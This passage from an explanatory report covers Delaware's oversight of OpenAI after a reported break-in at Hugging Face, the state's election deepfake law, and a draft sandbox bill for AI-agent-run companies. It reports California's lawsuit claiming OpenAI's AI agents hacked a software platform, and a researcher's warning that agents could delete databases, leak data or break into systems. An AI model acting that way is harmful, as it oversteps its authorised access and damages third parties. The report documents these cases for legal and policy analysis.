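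The campaign has a stronger case about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also set no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, the highest risk level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classified its Astra model as critical for hacking. In August it said it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released Astra.

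Neither state's conditions required OpenAI to keep the framework current. But the committee's power is defined partly in terms of the framework, since the committee can require more caution than the company's thresholds do. Where the company has no thresholds, the members must decide for themselves what is safe enough.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

The Delaware Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the break-in, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. It is a stronger measure than the regular meetings, where executives can choose how much to disclose, and it is the natural way to find out what the committee knew and when.

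California has moved faster. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Its central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

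Evidence from that lawsuit could help Jennings, although a case against directors would be harder to win than one against the company. Delaware courts judge failures of oversight by a test from *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if, in bad faith rather than through carelessness, they set up no system for learning about a central risk or ignore warnings that the system brings them. OpenAI has a standing safety committee whose chair attends the company's board meetings, which would probably defeat a claim that the directors set up no system. A claim that they ignored warnings would depend on whether the warnings of June and early July reached any director.

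### Consumer protection and charity law

Many other states are investigating OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection laws. Fifteen attorneys general, not including Jennings, wrote to Altman on 3 August 2026 in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run the tests safely.

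Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena on 20 August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the subpoena relies on a single state statute about deceptive trade practices and makes 16 requests, including one for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about a model test. The statute is an awkward fit, because Alabama may have to explain how an attack on another technology company deceived or mistreated consumers in Alabama.

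An earlier investigation fits consumer law better because it concerned how OpenAI treats its customers. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states, which numbered 42 according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the subpoena covered advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, and its treatment of minors and older people. If Delaware took part, it would have had the same standing as any other state.

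Jennings has the same consumer protection powers as other state attorneys general, and they are the main powers she can use with most AI companies. In January 2026 there was an outcry over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people were using to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Bonta ordered the company to stop, citing California law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Jennings also took action over Grok that month, and in October over the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which ran a service for chatting with AI characters. No charity controls either company, so she could object to what they did with people's images or data, but she had no standing to ask whether their directors were serving a mission and no say in who those directors were.

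Attorney General Kathy Jennings can question OpenAI about both consumer protection and its restructuring. Her director of fraud and consumer protection, Owen Lefkon, took part in the restructuring talks, so her office already has an official who knows both subjects. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes in a corporation's charter, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital.

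### What Delaware could do about a broken condition

Jennings would presumably begin with a letter and a meeting. If those failed, she could take the nonprofit's directors to the Court of Chancery and argue that they had breached their duty to the charity. The court can order specific actions, which suits most of the conditions. For instance, it could order the nonprofit to appoint the missing director, or the company to give the committee information it had withheld. It could also block a transaction before it closed. In a serious case, Jennings could ask the court to remove directors.

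Jennings would find it harder to act against the PBC's directors, because her charity powers cover only the nonprofit. If the directors released a model that the committee had told them to hold back, the nonprofit could dismiss them. It could also sue them as a stockholder, since its stake is far above the 2% that the PBC statute requires for such a suit. If the nonprofit did nothing, Jennings could sue its directors for failing to use their powers. Most of them would be the same people who had approved the release, so their inaction would be hard to defend. But the case could take months, and the model would stay in use during that time unless the judge granted an emergency order.

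A financial penalty on the nonprofit is a poor remedy for a breach of this kind, because the nonprofit would pay it from funds meant for the public whom Jennings represents. Consumer protection law is more useful because the penalties would fall on the business, but she would have to prove that the business had misled or mistreated consumers.

Delaware's corporation statute also lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a for-profit company or charity that abuses its corporate powers. Revoking OpenAI Group PBC's charter would threaten most of the nonprofit's wealth, so Jennings seems very unlikely to try. Undoing the recapitalization would be nearly as disruptive now that investors hold ordinary stock and the company has issued more of it.

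### A stock market listing

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, days before the multistate subpoena arrived. Not For Private Gain's September report mentions plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself change who appoints the directors, because that right belongs to the Class N stock. The danger is that the nonprofit might agree to give up some of its rights. Banks selling the shares could argue that investors would pay more for a company with conventional voting rights, and nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the board that would be raising the money. If the nonprofit agreed, Jennings would have the 21-day notice period to decide whether to go to court.

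A listing would also dilute the nonprofit's ordinary stake, making it easier for other stockholders to vote to remove a director. If the stake fell from 22.5% to 15%, they would need about 78% of the votes not held by the nonprofit, rather than 86%. The stake could also shrink under OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not ruled out taking its contribution from the nonprofit's shares.

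The committee's position is less certain than the Class N stock's, because part of its authority comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the contract would remain in force after a listing. The answer may become public during the offering, since a company that sells shares to the public has to describe who controls it, and investors would want to know that a charity's committee can stop its products.

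## Delaware's own AI measures: election deepfakes, the AI Commission and the agentic AI sandbox

Jennings's charity powers apply to almost no AI developer except OpenAI, but Delaware's legislature can make rules for everyone. In 2024 it criminalized some election deepfakes and set up an AI Commission. In 2025 it asked the Commission to plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. The sandbox is still a draft bill, which would let an AI agent run a company while protecting the owner from most of the company's debts.

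### What the election deepfake law forbids

House Bill 316 met almost no opposition. The Senate passed it on 27 June 2024 and the House gave final approval on 30 June, by 40 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Governor John Carney signed it on 9 October, less than four weeks before the general election. Delaware Senate Democrats (2024) illustrated the problem with a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before that year's New Hampshire primary.

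Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 15 of the Delaware Code*, as enacted, first requires a prosecutor to show that someone used digital technology to make or intentionally alter a realistic but false image, recording or video of a person. The material must either appear to a reasonable viewer to show a real person doing or saying something that never happened, or give that viewer a fundamentally different impression from the one the original would have given. The second alternative can cover genuine footage that someone has misleadingly edited.

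The item must depict a candidate or political party, so the law does not cover a fake of an election official announcing that the polls have closed unless a candidate or party also appears in it. The law also requires intent to injure the candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter.

The remaining elements are that the person distributing the item knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, and distributes it within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person depicted. For the general election of 3 November 2026, that period began on 5 August.

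The same item is lawful if it carries a disclosure stating that the image, video or audio "has been altered or artificially generated". In a video, the disclosure must stay on screen throughout, in easily readable type at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, a speaker must read it at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

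Satire and parody need no disclosure. News organisations may show a deepfake if they make clear that it is false or that its authenticity is in doubt, and internet services are not liable for what other people post. The law also exempted broadcasters and streaming platforms paid to run a deepfake if, for example, the advertiser had assured them that it was genuine, but this exemption was due to expire on 9 October 2025 unless the legislature extended it. Its expiry would matter mainly for advertisements by outside groups, because another clause appears to protect broadcasters when federal law requires them to run a candidate's advertisement.

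A violation is a class B misdemeanour, which carries up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,150. It becomes a class A misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail, if the offender intended to cause violence or had been convicted under the same law in the previous five years. Jennings's office would prosecute, since Delaware has no county district attorneys. A candidate depicted in the deepfake can also bring an expedited case in the Court of Chancery for damages and an order to stop its distribution. Political parties do not have that right. The court may make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, which could discourage a candidate with a doubtful case.

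Suppose a political group wants to defeat Ruth Ames, an invented candidate for the state senate. Ten days before the election, it posts a realistic 30-second video in which an AI-generated Ames tells donors that she will close the county's only hospital, which she never said. If the video lacks the required disclosure, the group has committed the offence. Ames can ask the court to have the video taken down, although she has little time.

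The group complies with this law if it displays the disclosure for all 30 seconds, in type as large as its biggest caption. It can keep the false claim about the hospital, so viewers would learn that the footage was artificial but not that Ames had no such plan. She would have to rely on defamation law to challenge the claim.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than most other speech, and it also protects many false statements. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez applied that principle to a California law that let candidates and others sue over deceptive election content. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

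In the 2024 ruling, Mendez reasoned that the state could answer false speech with more speech instead of suppressing it. He also rejected the label that California required on parodies. The label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so it would have filled Kohls's entire screen. At that stage, he left only the spoken disclosure for audio in force.

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, which makes distributing some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She found that Kohls had no standing, because the law did not cover his labelled parodies, and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for an injunction. She therefore did not decide whether the law violates the right to free speech.

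Delaware's law is easier to defend than California's because it exempts satire and lets anyone else publish a deepfake if they label it. Courts tend to accept disclosure rules more readily than bans, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for election advertising. But Delaware's rule on type size is essentially the one Mendez rejected. It could force a serious advertisement with large captions to use much of its screen for the label.

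The standard of knowledge is another weakness. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but Delaware can convict someone who should have known that a video was a deepfake. The required intent to injure or deceive might protect a voter who shares a convincing fake in good faith, but the text does not specify whether the intent must be the maker's or the distributor's. A court could solve this problem by reading the law narrowly, or it could strike out the faulty part and keep the rest, as the act allows. Neither the California nor the Minnesota ruling binds a court in Delaware.

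### The AI Commission

No legislator voted against House Bill 333, which created the Commission. LegiScan's *DE HB333* (2024) records votes of 34–0 in the House on 7 May 2024, 18–0 in the Senate on 20 June and 38–0 when the amended bill returned to the House on 25 June. Carney signed it on 17 July.

The Commission makes recommendations on the use and safety of AI to the General Assembly, the state's legislature, and to the Department of Technology and Information, which runs the state's computer systems. Plural's *HB 333* (2024) also lists a duty to inventory all generative AI in the state's executive, legislative and judicial agencies and to identify high-risk areas for its use. Such an inventory would let legislators distinguish an office that uses a chatbot to draft memos from one that uses it to help decide who receives benefits.

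Representative Krista Griffith chairs the Commission, whose members include legislators, state officials and people from the private sector. According to DataGuidance's *Delaware* (2024), an amendment introduced in April 2024 proposed seats for the secretaries of health and homeland security, the state election commissioner and the director of GEAR, a state body concerned with government efficiency.

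The Commission cannot make binding rules, so if it considers a use of AI dangerous, it has to persuade the legislature or an agency to act. It submits annual reports, beginning with its *Delaware AI Commission Final Report* (2024). Its governing statute expires on 17 July 2034, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 29 of the Delaware Code*. The most ambitious proposal to come out of its work so far is the sandbox bill.

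### From resolution to draft bill

House Joint Resolution 7 directed the Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a framework for testing new technologies that use agentic AI. The House passed it on 26 June 2025, the day it was introduced, and the Senate passed it on 30 June, according to Plural's *HJR 7* (2025). Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 23 July. CoastTV reported that the state was considering biotechnology, chemicals, health care, financial services and corporate governance as areas for testing, and that the Commission was to draft legislation by January 2026.

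Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the Commission, "We have way more questions than any kind of answer," according to Government Technology. She said an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not form a limited liability company (LLC) under existing procedures, which require human involvement. She asked whether Delaware should allow AI agents to form LLCs.

The resulting draft is dated 2 June 2026, five months after the deadline. Its principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. A subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan presented it. The draft deals almost entirely with corporate governance. It would create a new type of business managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies,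 as a test*, that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. The legislature has not created the sandbox, so no company can have entered it.

Spotlight Delaware (2026) expected the bill to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

### How an AI-run company would work

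The draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each AIC a single owner, called its member. An applicant to the sandbox must be a company or other organisation formed in Delaware, so an individual would have to set one up first. The AIC could own property, make contracts and sue or be sued in its own name. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether this included running a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it did but said he did not believe a company would do it in practice.

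The applicant would describe its test and the risks to the public, explain how it would shut the AI agent down, and list every Delaware rule from which it wanted an exemption. A new Sandbox Committee would have 30 days to decide, or longer in some cases. It could grant only the exemptions the applicant had requested, and the agency that enforces a rule could block an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws would continue to apply. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that the state would learn from the applications which rules companies wanted to escape.

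The committee would have ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two others, and the governor would appoint four. Since the governor also appoints the Secretary of State, one administration would control seven votes. The chief justice, the chair of the AI Commission and Jennings would have the other three. Applicants could not appeal a refusal, nor could anyone else appeal an approval.

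An approved test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox itself would close after 30 months. The AIC could deal only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. It could sell software to a hospital, for instance, but not to a patient. It would have to tell each counterparty that the state did not endorse the test and that any dispute would go to the Court of Chancery. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately on reasonable grounds, such as a suspected crime or harm to Delaware residents.

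### Who would pay for the damage

Zeberkiewicz described the liability shield as the incentive for entering the sandbox and compared it to that of an ordinary LLC, whose owners are not automatically responsible for its debts. The AIC's owner would have similar protection as long as the company was "adequately capitalized". Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum sum set by the Secretary of State, with at least that sum held in cash or near-cash. The draft does not specify the amount or require insurance. The owner would lose the protection by using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

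Suppose an AIC arranges freight for other businesses. It has assets of $3 million, no debts and a minimum capital requirement of $1 million. Its AI agent hires a haulier with a record of faulty brakes, and a crash does $10 million of damage to a stranger's warehouse. The warehouse's owner can sue the AIC. The draft makes that easier by presuming that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can work out from its training, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The company could not escape liability merely by arguing that software has no state of mind.

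The AIC can pay only $3 million, and the shield would normally stop the warehouse's owner from collecting the rest from the AIC's owner. An ordinary LLC's owner has the same defence, but the LLC's human manager could be personally liable for carelessly hiring the haulier, and an AIC might have no such manager. The warehouse's owner would then have to show that the AIC's owner was independently at fault, perhaps for deploying an agent with known defects, or sue someone else, such as the haulier.

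Another clause, however, requires the owner to add money as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this clause would require the owner to contribute more than $8 million after the crash, enough to cover the claim and restore the minimum capital. That would defeat the purpose of the shield. A court might limit the duty to losses the company could have expected, but the draft does not settle which clause prevails.

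### Arguments over the sandbox

Supporters argue that companies already use AI agents and that Delaware should learn how the agents behave before writing permanent rules. Callahan pointed out that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving agents access to its stock-trading platforms, and said that no party was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. A registered AIC would at least give a claimant a name, an address and some money to pursue. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into ordinary Delaware law if the tests succeed.

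Companies can already use AI agents without a new legal form. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Existing law generally holds a business to the contracts its software makes. The sandbox would add a separate company for the agent and a liability shield for its owner. The case for the shield is weaker than the case for testing. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

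The public might also learn less from the tests than supporters suggest. The draft exempts applicants' and participants' records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report but could decide whether to publish anything earlier. Since AICs could not deal with individuals, the tests would provide little evidence about how consumers fare.

Delaware's reliance on company fees gives it a financial interest in the outcome, but the sandbox would earn very little. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million. Companies already contribute more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Delaware would gain more from a permanent type of company that attracts AI businesses to the state and keeps them there.

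Critics also question how much influence the industry has had. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) promoted the plan together in *Fortune* and invited companies that build agentic systems to help develop it. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes the project as a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the scheme wrote the proposal with the founder of the company building it. This is a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies and would set their minimum capital. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the sandbox. Meyer replied "On it!" when the investor Mark Cuban called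 in April 2026 for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent.

### Other AI laws and the First State AI Institute

Delaware has been less permissive in health care. A law that took effect on 23 April 2026 bars AI agents and other nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses, physicians or physician assistants, or using those titles, according to Morrison Foerster. An AIC could ask the Sandbox Committee for an exemption, but the licensing agency could refuse.

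The House also passed two AI bills in the spring of 2026. House Bill 326 concerns scams in which criminals use AI to impersonate someone, often a relative who seems to need money urgently. Delaware House Democrats (2026) cited FBI figures showing more than 22,000 reports of AI-related fraud in 2025 and losses of almost $893 million. House Bill 306 expands the definitions of AI in Delaware's statutes.

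The First State AI Institute provides technical expertise but is not a regulator. Its director, Sunita Chandrasekaran of the University of Delaware, is developing AI agents that write computer code. Kevin Bhimani, an engineer on her team, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might delete a database, disclose private data or break into systems. The draft bill gives the institute no formal role, but the governor could appoint its researchers to the two committee seats reserved for people with AI experience.

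### Federal pressure

Congress could override any of these measures that conflict with federal law, and some of its members have tried to restrict state AI laws in general. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Representative Yvette Clarke objected at a 2025 hearing that Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into their tax bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

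President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a federal evaluation of state AI laws. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans urged the administration to scrutinize several, beginning with Colorado's broad AI Act. The evaluation covers whether state laws are consistent with the First Amendment, which could draw attention to Delaware's compulsory deepfake label. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the label would remain in force unless Congress or a court intervened.

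A different complaint about the sandbox is that Delaware would regulate AI too lightly. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026 asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He was concerned that owners and investors could escape liability, and he warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

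Comer will lose the chair when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027, which will also give them the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A Democratic chair could continue the inquiry but would be investigating a Democratic governor's plan.
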